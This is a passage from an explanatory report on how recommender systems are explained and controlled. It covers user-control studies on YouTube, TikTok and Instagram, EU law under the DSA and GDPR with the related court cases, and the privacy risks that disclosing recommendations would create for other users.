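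Asking YouTube not to recommend a channel was the most effective signal and also the most specific. After people made this request, the channel's share of later recommendations was about 0.1 percent, compared with 0.4 percent in the control group. Mozilla could not rule out that some people had given YouTube a reason to ignore the request, for example by finding the channel through search, but thought this was unlikely to explain every case.

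In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) got a much better result from the "Not interested" button, which had previously done worst. Their scripted accounts watched videos on an assigned topic until YouTube recommended more of it on the homepage, then each repeatedly used one method to remove it. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88 percent of the topic's recommendations on average.

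The two results are compatible. The scripted accounts rejected one topic persistently, whereas Mozilla's volunteers pressed the button when they felt like it and otherwise used YouTube as usual. YouTube may have inferred from their other viewing that they still liked similar videos. The button can evidently work for people who use it as consistently as the scripts did, but few people will use it that way.

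In a survey of 300 American adults who use YouTube, Liu and colleagues found that 44 percent did not know the "Not interested" button existed. Of those who did know, about 83 percent used it against unwanted recommendations, and they rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5. Mozilla's extension added a button that needed one click to give feedback, where YouTube needed at least two. People who saw the new button gave feedback about twice as often as those who did not, but the difference was statistically significant only when the researchers left out the heaviest users of the controls.

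Mozilla also recommended labels that describe what a control will do, such as "Block future recommendations on this topic", instead of the opinion it expresses. With a label like this, users would know how YouTube generalises from their click. They could also test the control more easily, by checking whether the topic still appeared in their recommendations.

### When an unwanted topic returns on TikTok

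Kaplan and colleagues tested more recent controls in TikTok's mobile app, using scripted accounts. They recorded the data one account sent to TikTok as it watched and skipped videos, then sent the same data from new accounts. TikTok treated these copies as if they had watched the videos themselves. In a trial, four copies received about as many cooking videos as the original account, and far more than accounts with no history. The researchers could therefore give several accounts the same viewing history, make them behave differently and compare the results.

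The study covered cooking, fitness and sports betting. In the first phase, each account searched for its topic, watched 25 of the results, and then went through 200 videos in its main feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. A language model was used to classify videos as on or off topic based on their descriptions, hashtags and similar text. Cooking and sports betting each reached 44.5 percent of the feed, and fitness reached 38 percent. For accounts that had shown no interest in the topics, cooking made up 8.5 percent of the feed, and fitness and sports betting made up 1.5 percent each.

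Copies of these accounts then tried to remove the topic from their feeds. In a preliminary test with cooking, two copies kept watching the cooking videos, two skipped them, and two marked them "Not interested". Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5 percent of the feed for the copies that kept watching, 16 percent for those that skipped and 4.75 percent for those that used the button. The last figure was not significantly different from that for accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking. The copies that used the button watched each cooking video before marking it, so the explicit signal outweighed the implicit one.

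Kaplan and colleagues then ran the experiment five times for each topic. After 200 videos of skipping or rejecting the topic, some accounts continued as before and others started watching it again. They counted a "relapse" when an account that had resumed watching the topic received significantly more of it than one still rejecting it.

| Topic | Runs in which "Not interested" beat skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
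|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The button usually worked better than skipping, and its effect was more likely to last. There were 11 relapses after skipping and 5 after using the button. This overall pattern is more convincing than any single run, which is weak evidence because it compares only two accounts.

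The word "relapse" suits some of these cases better than others, since the topic returned only after the accounts had started watching it again. Someone who has rediscovered cooking would want the feed to show it again, but someone trying to give up sports betting might watch a few clips in a weak moment and still want their earlier request to stand. TikTok receives the same signals from both people. Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest that renewed watching sometimes overrides the earlier request, without TikTok asking the user which signal should count.

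The button may also work less well for real users than it did for these accounts. It sits in the "Share" menu or appears after a long press on the video, so many people may never find it. The scripted accounts rejected every video they recognised as on the topic, and they developed no new interest that might have replaced that topic. Kaplan and colleagues stress that their results do not contradict users who say the button fails them, since a measurable reduction can still be smaller than a person expects.

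### Letting users see what a control has done

With both buttons, users have to work out the effect from their feeds. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two problems in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*: users cannot see how the system produces its recommendations, and they can do little to change them. An explanation addresses only the first problem, and a button with unclear effects addresses only part of the second.

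The researchers designed a mock-up of a TikTok-like app that tackles both, and discussed it with 19 people. Users can adjust sliders to set how much the system relies on each of five kinds of data, such as search history or a person's age and location, and can choose whether recent or older behaviour counts for more. A coloured icon on each video shows which kind of data contributed most to the recommendation, so a user who turns up one slider should see more icons of the matching colour. A "data diary" lists recent actions beside the changes they caused in the feed, which would help people who cannot connect what they did with what they now see.

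Participants said that these features helped them understand how their actions affected recommendations. The mock-up had no recommender behind it, so although the interviews show that people found the idea clear and appealing, they don't show that a real system could deliver it. The slider for friends' activity and "similar user profiles" is the part of the design closest to collaborative filtering. A neighbour method could give other users less weight in a prediction, but a factor model has no separate contribution from other users that a slider could reduce. A diary would have a similar problem, because some changes in a feed result from other people's actions.

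### Profiles in plain language

Another approach is to replace the unreadable profile with one in ordinary language. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the system write a short description of each user from their ratings or behaviour. The user could edit this description freely, and the system would then choose recommendations using only that text.

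Their invented example shows why a person might need to edit the profile. A user has liked *The Shawshank Redemption*, *Star Trek* and *Kill Bill* and disliked *The Hangover*, *Saving Private Ryan* and *Memento*. The system concludes, among other things, that the user likes films about prison and dislikes romantic comedies, and it recommends *The Green Mile* and *The Waterboy*. The user rewrites the profile to say that they dislike drunken behaviour but welcome more refined romantic comedies, and the new recommendations include *Roman Holiday*. The original ratings fit both profiles, and only the user could say which was right.

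A profile like this could also describe what people want in future, even if that differs from what they have done. The person trying to give up sports betting could say so in a sentence. New users could write a profile instead of rating films, and people could take their profile to another service.

Most importantly, the proposed system would base its recommendations only on the profile. If it recommends *Roman Holiday* because the profile mentions refined romantic comedies, the explanation refers to something the system actually used. An earlier system from some of the same researchers described a user's tastes in sentences built from templates, but its recommender also relied on numerical weights that the sentences left out.

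A system that relies only on a text profile of a few sentences can't use patterns that collaborative filtering finds but nobody could put into words. However, Radlinski and colleagues cite research suggesting that even a simple written summary can produce recommendations not far from those of collaborative filtering. A longer profile would hold more information but be harder to check. A short one could not list every film a person has seen, so the system might need other data to avoid recommending those films again.

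Another objection to written profiles comes from MovieLens, where members' guesses were useful because they concerned a particular film. Numerical summaries of their earlier guesses could not replace them. A written profile describes general tastes, so it might also miss what a person knows about a particular film. Users could still use the profile to correct a wrong inference, which is a more modest aim than predicting a rating.

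Users may also edit their profiles badly. Radlinski and colleagues report that people who edited their profiles in early document-filtering systems did not improve the results, though those profiles consisted of keywords. Profiles written in plain language can be ambiguous. "Star Wars" can mean a film, a series or a fictional universe, and two people who ask for something funny may want different things. People's choices may also contradict their descriptions of themselves, and then the system has to follow one or the other.

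In a small trial, Radlinski and colleagues gave LaMDA, a Google language model, one-line requests such as "space exploration movies that are funny". It suggested suitable films with short reasons, but in one of them it wrongly described *Se7en* as revealing its killer from the beginning. Language models have improved a great deal since then, but a readable profile does not guarantee that the model will describe the films correctly.

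### How Instagram turns behaviour into a list of interests

Meta has since added an editable list of interests to Instagram. *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced the feature, called Your Algorithm, in December 2025 for Reels, Instagram's short videos. It expanded to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the rest of Instagram in June. Users see an AI-generated summary of the topics that influence their recommendations, and they can ask for more or less of a topic or type in a new one. According to Search Engine Land, TikTok's Manage Topics tool is less personal because it offers everyone generic categories such as travel. Meta's *User Control* also lists custom feeds on Threads, which show posts about topics or from people the user selects.

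*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind Your Algorithm. Suppose Ana has watched several videos about marathons and mountain races. A language model reads a selection of her recent activity, chosen to cover a range of topics and not only the latest ones, and proposes interests such as "trail running".

The system then looks for evidence in Ana's own history, a step the engineers call grounding. One method compares the content of the posts with the phrase "trail running". Another converts the phrase into an embedding, learned from many people's behaviour, and finds which of Ana's past actions lie close to it. The system drops an inferred interest with fewer than three supporting actions. If the same actions support both "trail running" and "mountain races", it can treat the two as duplicates for her, even if they are different interests for somebody else.

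The system checks the remaining interests for sensitive or prohibited topics, ranks them, and displays some of them. If Ana removes "reality TV" or adds "painting", the system stores her choice separately from its own inferences. Her choice stays in force until she changes it, regardless of what the system infers later. An inferred interest can expire when the evidence for it fades.

The recommender also uses each interest to find posts. It can search for the phrase itself, with rewordings adapted to Ana's profile. It can look for posts whose embeddings are close to that of the phrase, or for posts close to the actions that supported the interest. It can also generate candidates with a model that takes the user and the interest as input. "Painting" has no supporting actions at first, so the recommender depends on searches by topic. Once Ana has responded to some paintings, it can use those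 responses to find more posts.

The new candidates join the ordinary ones before ranking. They would usually rank lower because the ranking model has no record of Ana enjoying paintings. The system therefore raises their scores temporarily and may reserve a few of the top positions for them. It also counts the matching posts she has recently received and adds fewer when there are too many, so that one request doesn't fill her feed.

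The list is in ordinary language, but the system still relies on collaborative filtering. It uses other people's behaviour to decide which of Ana's actions are evidence of an interest and to find posts that suit it.

### How accurate is the list?

Guo and colleagues showed 393 people the interests the system had inferred about them and collected 7,261 ratings. People judged about 88.5 percent of these interests accurate. This is a good result for inferences drawn mostly from behaviour, though a broad interest such as "travel" is easier to accept than a narrow one.

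In 41 percent of the cases where people rejected an inferred interest, they had viewed the content without being personally interested in it. In 29 percent the interest had been temporary, and in 21 percent people said they had no personal interest. The system had often recorded correctly what people watched but inferred the wrong reason. The user can correct such an error by deleting one line, whereas more behavioural data might not fix it, because someone who keeps watching videos for a friend or out of disgust leaves much the same record as an enthusiast.

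The 88.5 percent figure doesn't measure missing interests. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues compared the first ten interests generated by their language model with a fuller list that users had confirmed and completed. About 81 percent of the ten were on the user's list, but they covered only 29 percent of it. The test came before grounding and the selection for display, and ten entries can cover only part of a long list. Requiring three supporting actions makes the profile more accurate but less complete. When profiles were compared with a reference profile written by a language model, the requirement raised the share of correct interests from 69.9 to 77.4 percent and reduced the share of reference interests retained from 46.2 to 28.7 percent.

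Meta had good reason to favour accuracy over completeness, since a wrong entry is embarrassing and a missing one is easy to overlook. But users can delete a false interest as soon as they see it, while they may not think to ask about an unlisted interest that influences their feed.

### What happens after an edit?

Among users who went on to view more than ten videos, an average of 79.6 percent of the interests each user added were matched by at least one video later the same day. A separate language model examined the videos themselves and classified 87.2 percent of those shown for an added interest as matching it.

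Instagram often recommends popular topics anyway, so some matching videos would have appeared without the edit. To measure the effect of the edit itself, Guo and colleagues randomly assigned users to versions of the system with successive parts switched off. Switching off all the parts reduced same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points. The search for matching candidates accounted for 13.7 points, the reserved positions for 11.1 and the higher scores for 8.7, though these shares depend on the order in which the engineers removed the parts. Together with the 79.6 percent figure, this suggests that a little under half of newly added interests would have received a matching video without these parts. The comparison is approximate because the experiment used a slightly narrower measure.

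One video a day is a low threshold, but matching posts also made up at least 5 percent of recommendations for 82.6 percent of eligible users with a declared interest.

People liked 11.55 percent of these posts, compared with 9.90 percent of their other recommendations, and their ratio of positive to negative responses through Instagram's content controls was more than twice as high. But they skipped these posts within three seconds slightly more often and spent 10 percent less time on each. The comparison was not randomised, so the posts may have differed in other ways, such as length. Still, if success were measured by viewing time alone, people might appear to have been wrong to ask for these topics, even though they liked the posts more often.

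The evidence on removing interests is less complete. Instagram already had a filter that removed posts on a suppressed topic, and Guo and colleagues tested an addition that also lowers the rank of similar posts among ordinary recommendations. In a randomised experiment, suppressed interests reappeared less often with the addition than with the filter alone:

| Time after the interest was suppressed | Reduction in reappearance |
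|---|---|
| Same day | 11.8% |
| 7 days | 21.8% |
| 14 days | 15.3% |
| 28 days | 24.0% |

These are relative reductions. If a suppressed interest had reappeared for 50 users in 100 with the old filter, a 24 percent reduction would leave 38. The published figures do not give the starting level, so a user cannot tell how likely "reality TV" is to return. They also compare the new filter only with the old one, so they do not show the full effect of suppressing an interest. Outsiders could measure that effect with copied accounts, as Kaplan and colleagues did on TikTok.

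Instagram keeps an explicit choice in force, which would suit the person avoiding sports betting better than TikTok's apparent mixture of signals. But users whose tastes change have to remember the old choice and undo it, which is easier with a visible list of past choices than with a button that leaves no visible record.

### What the list leaves out

The list is a ranked selection from a larger set of interests, and Guo and colleagues state that it is not the system's entire internal state. The larger set is built on a recommender that has its own embeddings and predictions. Radlinski and colleagues propose replacing the hidden profile with text, whereas Instagram uses the text as an additional input and keeps the hidden profile.

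The system could connect 54.4 percent of the actions in people's histories to at least one interest it had retained. The ordinary recommender can still learn from the other 45.6 percent, which matched no interest in the profile. A language-model judge found that only 77.2 percent of the matched actions supported the interest they were matched to.

A recommender learns habits as well as interests. A feed may rank a football argument highly because the system predicts that Ana will reply to it, or favour short videos late at night because she usually watches them to the end. A list of topics doesn't show that she is easily drawn into arguments. If she removes "football" from the list, she may see fewer football posts but just as many arguments about other topics.

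The checks for sensitive topics also limit what users can inspect. There are good reasons not to display a guess about somebody's health or sexuality, especially on a phone that other people may see. But keeping a topic off the list does not erase the underlying behaviour, and a model could still learn the same pattern from it. Users may therefore be least able to inspect the most sensitive patterns.

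Editing the list also does not change the learned model's parameters. The part of the system that carries out Ana's request only finds, promotes and limits posts. The model learns from the edit indirectly, through Ana's responses to the posts she is then shown. She can remove "trail running" from the list, but she cannot see which other users' behaviour led the system to associate it with a particular brand of shoes.

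Instagram partly connects the list to individual recommendations by putting labels such as "From Running" on posts recommended because of a listed interest. Guo and colleagues distinguish between the source that supplied a post and the interest that the post matches. A post may match "running" even though the system found it in some other way. The label is therefore a post hoc explanation unless the system assigns it based on the source rather than just the match, in which case it names part of what produced the recommendation.

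Meta could make the list easier to check, without exposing the rest of the model, by showing users the past actions behind each interest. The system already links each inferred interest to the actions that support it, but Instagram's announcement describes only topics and controls. If Ana could open "trail running" and see the posts behind it, she might recognise three videos that her brother had watched on her phone. She could then remove those videos from the evidence as well as the interest from the list.

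## What must platforms tell users by law?

Meta offers Instagram's list of interests voluntarily and could withdraw it, but EU law makes some disclosures mandatory. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, requires online platforms to describe their recommender systems and the largest ones to offer a feed that does not profile the user. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds rights to information about automated decisions.

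### A description in the terms and conditions

Article 27 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. Platforms must explain why they suggest certain information, including at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. They must also list any options users have for changing the parameters. If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them at any time, with a control that is "directly and easily accessible" from the section of the platform where the ranking happens.

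Platforms must explain in their terms and conditions why they suggest something, and those terms are the same for everybody. A platform can apparently comply by describing how its system works in general, without telling Ana why it recommended film D.

The DSA is stricter about advertising. Article 26 requires platforms to let users find out, in real time and directly from each advertisement, the main parameters that determined who would see it. This difference may help explain why Guo and Wei found advertising cues beside the content more often than cues about recommendations. Notices on individual videos, including TikTok's false ones about comments, seem to go beyond what Article 27 requires.

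### What is a "main parameter" of a collaborative filter?

In Article 27, "parameters" seems to mean the considerations that determine what users see. In machine learning, a parameter is usually a number the model has learned, such as a latent factor. The word can hardly have that meaning here, because nobody could present 50 unlabelled numbers as criteria in plain language.

The user-based system that recommended film D to Ana has at least four candidates: her ratings, other people's ratings, the measure of similarity and the number of neighbours. Her ratings and other people's clearly qualify, because the system could not make a prediction without them.

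The two settings are harder to classify. Both can change the prediction, as the worked example showed, but most readers would learn nothing from the word "cosine". A description in the spirit of Article 27 might read:

"We predict your rating of a film from other members' ratings. We give the most weight to members who rate films similarly to you, because their ratings are the best guide to your taste. A low rating from someone with the opposite taste raises our prediction. If no similar member has rated a film, we use its average rating."

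This takes four sentences and includes a reason for the most important weighting. A platform that mentioned only "your ratings and viewing history" would leave out its use of other users' data, which is what makes the method collaborative, so it probably would not satisfy a duty to disclose the most significant criteria.

A large feed is harder to describe. A list of the sixty or so quantities that X's ranking model estimates would not be plain language. An unranked list of signals would probably not be enough either, since Article 27 requires reasons for their relative importance. But it does not require numbers, so a platform could cut the weight of replies enough to reorder a feed and still accurately call them "very important" in its terms and conditions.

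The most useful criterion to disclose may be what the system tries to predict. If Ana knew that her feed favoured posts she was likely to reply to, she could understand why she kept seeing arguments, even without knowing the weights.

### A feed without profiling

Article 38 applies only to very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one option not based on profiling for each of their recommender systems. The GDPR defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their interests or behaviour.

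The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. In draft guidelines, the EDPB (2025) treats analysing behaviour to make predictions as profiling. It also notes that recommenders can use data about other users' behaviour, which a footnote calls "collaborative filtering". A collaborative recommender that uses Ana's history therefore cannot be the option not based on profiling that Article 38 requires.

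Strangers' behaviour can still affect the alternative feed. When TikTok announced its unpersonalised version, Tubefilter (2023) reported that it would mix videos popular in the user's area with videos from accounts the user follows. Popularity depends on what other people watch, but measuring it does not involve evaluating the user. Similarly, the Board gives the example of a shop that shows every visitor its bestsellers first. Even Amazon's "Customers who bought this also bought" might qualify if everyone who opened a product's page saw the same list, because the list, though produced by collaborative filtering, would depend on the product rather than the visitor's own record.

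Article 38 gives users an alternative to the profiled feed but does not explain how the profiled feed works. A chronological feed is easy to understand and fairly easy to check. Users who switch between the two feeds can see some of the posts that the profiled one leaves out. FeedVis similarly showed Facebook users the friends' posts that were missing from their feeds.

Smaller platforms do not have to offer a feed without profiling. Article 27 requires a control for switching between options only where several exist, so users of a platform with a single personalised feed may have no alternative.

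### Information about automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are made without human involvement and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for example if they have explicitly consented. At least for such decisions, Articles 13 and 14 require companies to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences, and Article 15 lets people request it.

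The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted these rights broadly. The first case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. In December 2023, the court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A company can therefore be responsible for a decision even if another company acts on the result.

The second case, decided in February 2025, began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

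This would be a demanding standard for a recommender. It would exclude a post hoc explanation based on a factor the system never used. It would probably allow a "what if" explanation, such as telling Ana how far the prediction for film D would fall without her rating of film A.

Whether the standard applies to recommendations depends on how much they affect people. The final version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) does not rule out that recommending content is a "decision" under Article 22, notably when it can have serious consequences. The draft mentions recommenders for housing and job offers. Under earlier guidance that the draft cites, it matters whether a decision could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged impact, or lead to exclusion or discrimination.

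Meta objected to the draft on this point, arguing that Article 22 is meant for decisions about matters such as credit, health care, employment and university admission, and that ordinary personalisation has no comparable effect. Meta also said the draft implied that any recommender could be covered. That reading overstates the Board's position, which refers to "some cases". Meta's complaint that the Board gives no clear test of a significant effect is more convincing.

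Article 22 probably does not apply to recommendations of films or most single posts. The case for applying it is much stronger when a platform recommends job advertisements to one group of people and not another. A social media feed is harder to judge, because the effect of each video may be trivial while the combined effect of hundreds of similar ones is not. Under the GDPR's recitals, which guide its interpretation, people should be told about profiling and its consequences even when Article 22 does not apply. Even so, Ana has no clear right to know why the platform recommended film D to her.

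### Equal options and a pause in profiling

The Board adopted its final guidelines on 17 September 2026, about a year after the draft. They explain how the DSA and the GDPR interact. They do not bind courts, but data protection authorities are likely to follow them.

According to the final guidelines, platforms should present the profiled and unprofiled options equally and not nudge users towards profiling. They should respect the user's choice and, while the unprofiled option is active, stop collecting and processing personal data to profile the user.

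Suppose Ana uses a chronological feed for a month and likes 200 posts. The platform can still show her likes to her friends, but under the draft guidelines it should not use them to update her embedding for when she returns to the personalised feed. The draft also covers people who switch feeds several times a day. The platform should not profile them while they are using the feed that isn't based on profiling.

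The draft went further, allowing platforms to use a profiled recommender only after the user has chosen it. The summary of the final guidelines calls for equal presentation but does not mention this condition.

The draft drew 33 responses, 18 of them from companies and business associations, according to the EDPB (2026) report on the consultation. Meta argued that neither equal presentation nor the ban on profiling appears in the DSA or the GDPR. It said Article 38 requires an accessible option but not a choice on first use. Meta also warned that equal presentation would turn personalised social networks into generic information services and interfere with its right to conduct a business.

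European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based association, took the opposite view. Its *Consultation Response by European Digital Rights for the Draft EDPB Guidelines* (2025) welcomes all three demands as ways to strengthen users' choice. It criticises the Board for describing recommenders mainly as useful, without mentioning that companies also use them to maximise screen time. EDRi wanted the Board to consider whether large-scale personalisation without consent is compatible with the GDPR at all.

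Meta is right that the DSA does not state these requirements. The Board derives them from the GDPR, which requires companies to collect no more data than they need and to build data protection into their products. An option without profiling also means less if the company keeps building the profile in the background. After the consultation, the Board kept the pause but clarified that it concerns profiling for recommendations and that not all recommenders pose risks.

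Meta's practical objection has more force. It said people move between personalised and chronological feeds without expecting one to make the other worse, and that stopping data collection at each switch would be technically difficult. Without that data, Ana's profile would be a month out of date when she returned. If she left because she did not want Meta to profile her, this is what she asked for. But if she only wanted to see the latest posts first, she might be happy for the system to keep learning. Switching feeds can mean either, just as "Not interested" can refer to a video or a whole topic. A platform could ask her which she meant, as long as the question did not steer her towards profiling.

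The pause would also make the system easier to understand. Users would know that nothing they did in one feed affected the other. But they could not easily check this, because the personalised feed changes for many other reasons.

### Court cases over the choice of feed

The first major dispute about these rules was over whether users could find the unprofiled feed and stay in it. In April 2025, Bits of Freedom, Convocation Research + Design, EDRi and GFF (2025) complained that Meta had made the option counter-intuitive and prevented people from setting it as the default. In September, Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, took Meta to court in Amsterdam, shortly before a parliamentary election.

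*Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes how Facebook and Instagram returned users to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved between some of its sections. On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court found that this violated Articles 27 and 38. The judges reasoned that users must act deliberately to choose a feed without profiling, and that moving to another section is not a deliberate choice to undo it. Having to choose again each time leads to "choice fatigue".

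The court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choices and to make the option directly accessible where it had been hard to find, including on Facebook's home page and in Reels. Meta faced a penalty of 100,000 euros for each day it failed to comply, up to 5 million euros. According to SpaceDaily, a Meta spokesperson told AFP that the company fundamentally disagreed with the decision and had already made substantial changes to meet its obligations.

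Meta told the court that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. It introduced them for most users on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling. About 4 percent of users were not due to receive them until mid-March because of technical problems.

Meta also appealed, but before the hearing it withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) therefore deals mainly with the urgency of the case and the penalty. On 10 March 2026, the court upheld the orders and raised the maximum penalty to 10 million euros, though Bits of Freedom had asked for 100 million. At the daily rate, Meta would reach the new maximum in 100 days, compared with 50 days for the old one.

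On some versions of Instagram, people reach the other feed through a small downward arrow beside "For You". Bits of Freedom also argued that this arrow was too unclear, but the court rejected the argument because it found it plausible that users recognise the arrow as a menu. The judges may be right, but evidence from users would have been better, since many people in the YouTube survey did not know about the "Not interested" button.

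The victory is also limited because the ruling is preliminary and covers users in only one country. Meta has announced full proceedings on whether it broke the DSA, and by May 2026 it had appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which checks whether lower courts applied the law correctly. If Meta wins, Dutch users may lose the changes. Meta argues that the European Commission and regulators should decide such questions, not national courts, though Fabbri points out that people can also enforce the DSA privately.

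By late July 2026, the Commission had not published an official interpretation of what Article 27 requires of these controls. EDRi (2026) has filed a complaint that YouTube's option without profiling is also hard to reach.

### How many people choose the other feed?

No platform seems to have published the share of its users who choose the feed that doesn't use profiling. The Commission does not appear to have a good figure either, since in August 2025 it invited bids for research into how often people use recommender controls, including the switch to that feed.

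Even a reliable figure would be hard to interpret if an app returned users to the profiled feed every time they opened it. Low use of the alternative might mean that people preferred personalised posts, never found the option, or grew tired of choosing it. Meta could learn more by comparing Dutch users' choices before and after January 2026. The 4 percent who kept the old interface for longer would be a useful comparison group if the technical problems had affected users roughly at random.

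The number also matters less than it may seem. Even if only one person in a hundred wanted a chronological feed, the right to one would still matter to that person. But the other 99 would get all their recommendations from the profiled feed, and Article 38 would not require platforms to tell them anything more about it.

### The Commission's case against TikTok

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's For You feed breaches the DSA. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. This can harm people's mental health when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image.

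The TikTok case concerns Articles 34 and 35, which require very large platforms to assess the risks of their systems and take effective measures to reduce them. It does not concern what TikTok tells its users. A platform could describe its recommender perfectly in its terms and conditions and still violate these articles.

*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators analysed around 20,000 videos, along with internal documents and data. They focused on videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. They found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that "Not interested" stopped working after a while. Kaplan and colleagues saw something similar with their accounts, but only in some runs and only when the accounts started watching the topic again.

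Officials said they had not needed access to the exact algorithm, which supports the idea that regulators can judge a feed by its results, as outside auditors do. However, the Commission keeps its test methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, so independent researchers cannot repeat the tests. TikTok can examine the evidence and has called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine the company up to 6 percent of its global annual revenue.

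TikTok's published risk report gives readers little to check. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that the report rates the risk as "Medium" after safeguards. The main safeguard is a model that avoids showing too many similar videos in a row, but TikTok does not specify how many are too many. As evidence, TikTok cites removals of videos that broke its rules, although the safeguard is for videos that follow them. TikTok also reports how many people use its controls, but not whether the controls work.

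The case could still make recommendations easier to understand. The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. A user who had asked for more cooking videos would then know why those videos appeared. The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children.

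In an undated review, the accountancy firm KPMG counted 58 requests for information that the Commission had sent to platforms under the DSA. Most concerned risk assessment, and recommender systems were the next most common subject. Fifteen led to investigations, three of which had ended, one with a fine and two with binding commitments.

### China and the United States

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require services to tell users clearly that an algorithm is making recommendations and to publish its basic principles, purpose and main mechanisms. Smaller services as well as very large ones must let users turn off personalised recommendations. Users must also be able to choose or delete the tags that a service uses to target them.

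The DSA has no equivalent right to edit tags. The right suits a system that stores labels such as "likes football", which a user can read and remove. It would help Ana less if a service described her with latent factors, because deleting a tag would leave her embedding unchanged. Recent Chinese proposals focus on children. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) reports that China consulted on new regulations for minors' internet use in September 2026.

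Two US states, New York and California, passed laws in 2024 that restrict personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents. The laws define these feeds largely by their use of data about the user, so they would affect many collaborative recommenders. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include large platforms, has challenged California's law in court. If a parent consents, both laws allow a platform to show a teenager the usual feed without explaining how it chooses posts.

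## What stands in the way of fuller disclosure?

None of these laws clearly entitles Ana to know whose behaviour led a service to recommend film D. A law that did would affect Ben, Cara and Dev as well as the company. Companies also argue that disclosure would help manipulators and competitors, and some scholars doubt that seeing inside a system achieves much.

### Other people's privacy

In the worked example, the prediction for Ana is 1.4 points above her average, and Ben's rating accounts for 0.8 of those points. If the service showed her this breakdown and everyone's similarity scores, she could work out that Ben rated the film 2 points above his own average.

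Leaving out Ben's name might not protect him. The Netflix Prize ratings had no names either, and Netflix told entrants that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably find themselves in the data. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that this was wrong. The paper's program compares a few facts about a person with every record in the file, giving more weight to films that few people have rated. It accepts the best match only if that match scores well above the second best.

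| What someone knows about a customer | Records this singles out |
|---|---|
| 2 ratings, with dates correct to within 3 days | 68% |
| 8 ratings, 2 of them possibly wrong, with dates correct to within 14 days | 99% |
| 8 ratings of films outside the 500 most rated, 2 of them possibly wrong, with no dates | 84% |

The method works because the interaction matrix is mostly empty. Most customers in the file had a record unlike anyone else's, even when the researchers compared which films people had rated and ignored the scores.

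The percentages assume that somebody already has the information. To test the method on real people, Narayanan and Shmatikov took the public ratings of a few dozen users of the film site IMDb and found very strong matches for two. One matched record included ratings that the person had not made public, from which the researchers inferred political views and guessed at religious ones. Nobody could confirm the two matches, and they do not show how many customers were at risk. But a conversation with a colleague about films might supply enough detail to find their record.

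Unreadable numbers are not necessarily private either. In *Encoded but Exposed*, Beková and Alves (2026) studied embeddings that language models produce from descriptions of films and books. Someone with the same model can embed other descriptions of known films and look for the closest match to a given embedding. Among 5,000 films, this usually ranked the right title at or near the top. Once the titles were known, a few ratings could again identify users.

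A service can also reveal people's behaviour without publishing any records. *You Might Also Like* (Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, 2011) examines public lists of related items, such as "Customers who bought this also bought". Someone who knows many of the books in a person's collection can watch the lists for those books. If the same new title rises in several lists at once, the person has probably just added it to the collection.

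On LibraryThing, a site where people catalogue their books, this method produced about 58 guesses per user, half of them correct. With stricter settings it produced 6 guesses, 90 percent of them correct. The test favoured the method, because the researchers chose three very active users and already knew 200 of each one's books. They could not check most of their guesses about Amazon customers, though a few customers later reviewed the product they were guessed to have bought. Obscure purchases are the easiest to infer, and large sites are generally safer because one purchase hardly changes their lists.

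*ReuseKNN* (Müllner, Lex and colleagues, 2022) describes a more direct weakness in user-based systems. Suppose somebody knows that Ben gave films A, B and C a 4, a 3 and a 2, and opens an account with the same ratings. If the system uses only the nearest neighbour, it will predict a 5 for film D, which is the rating Ben gave it. If it uses all three neighbours, it will predict 4.4, which reveals less about Ben's rating. An explanation that listed each neighbour's contribution would undo this protection.

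### What the remedies take away

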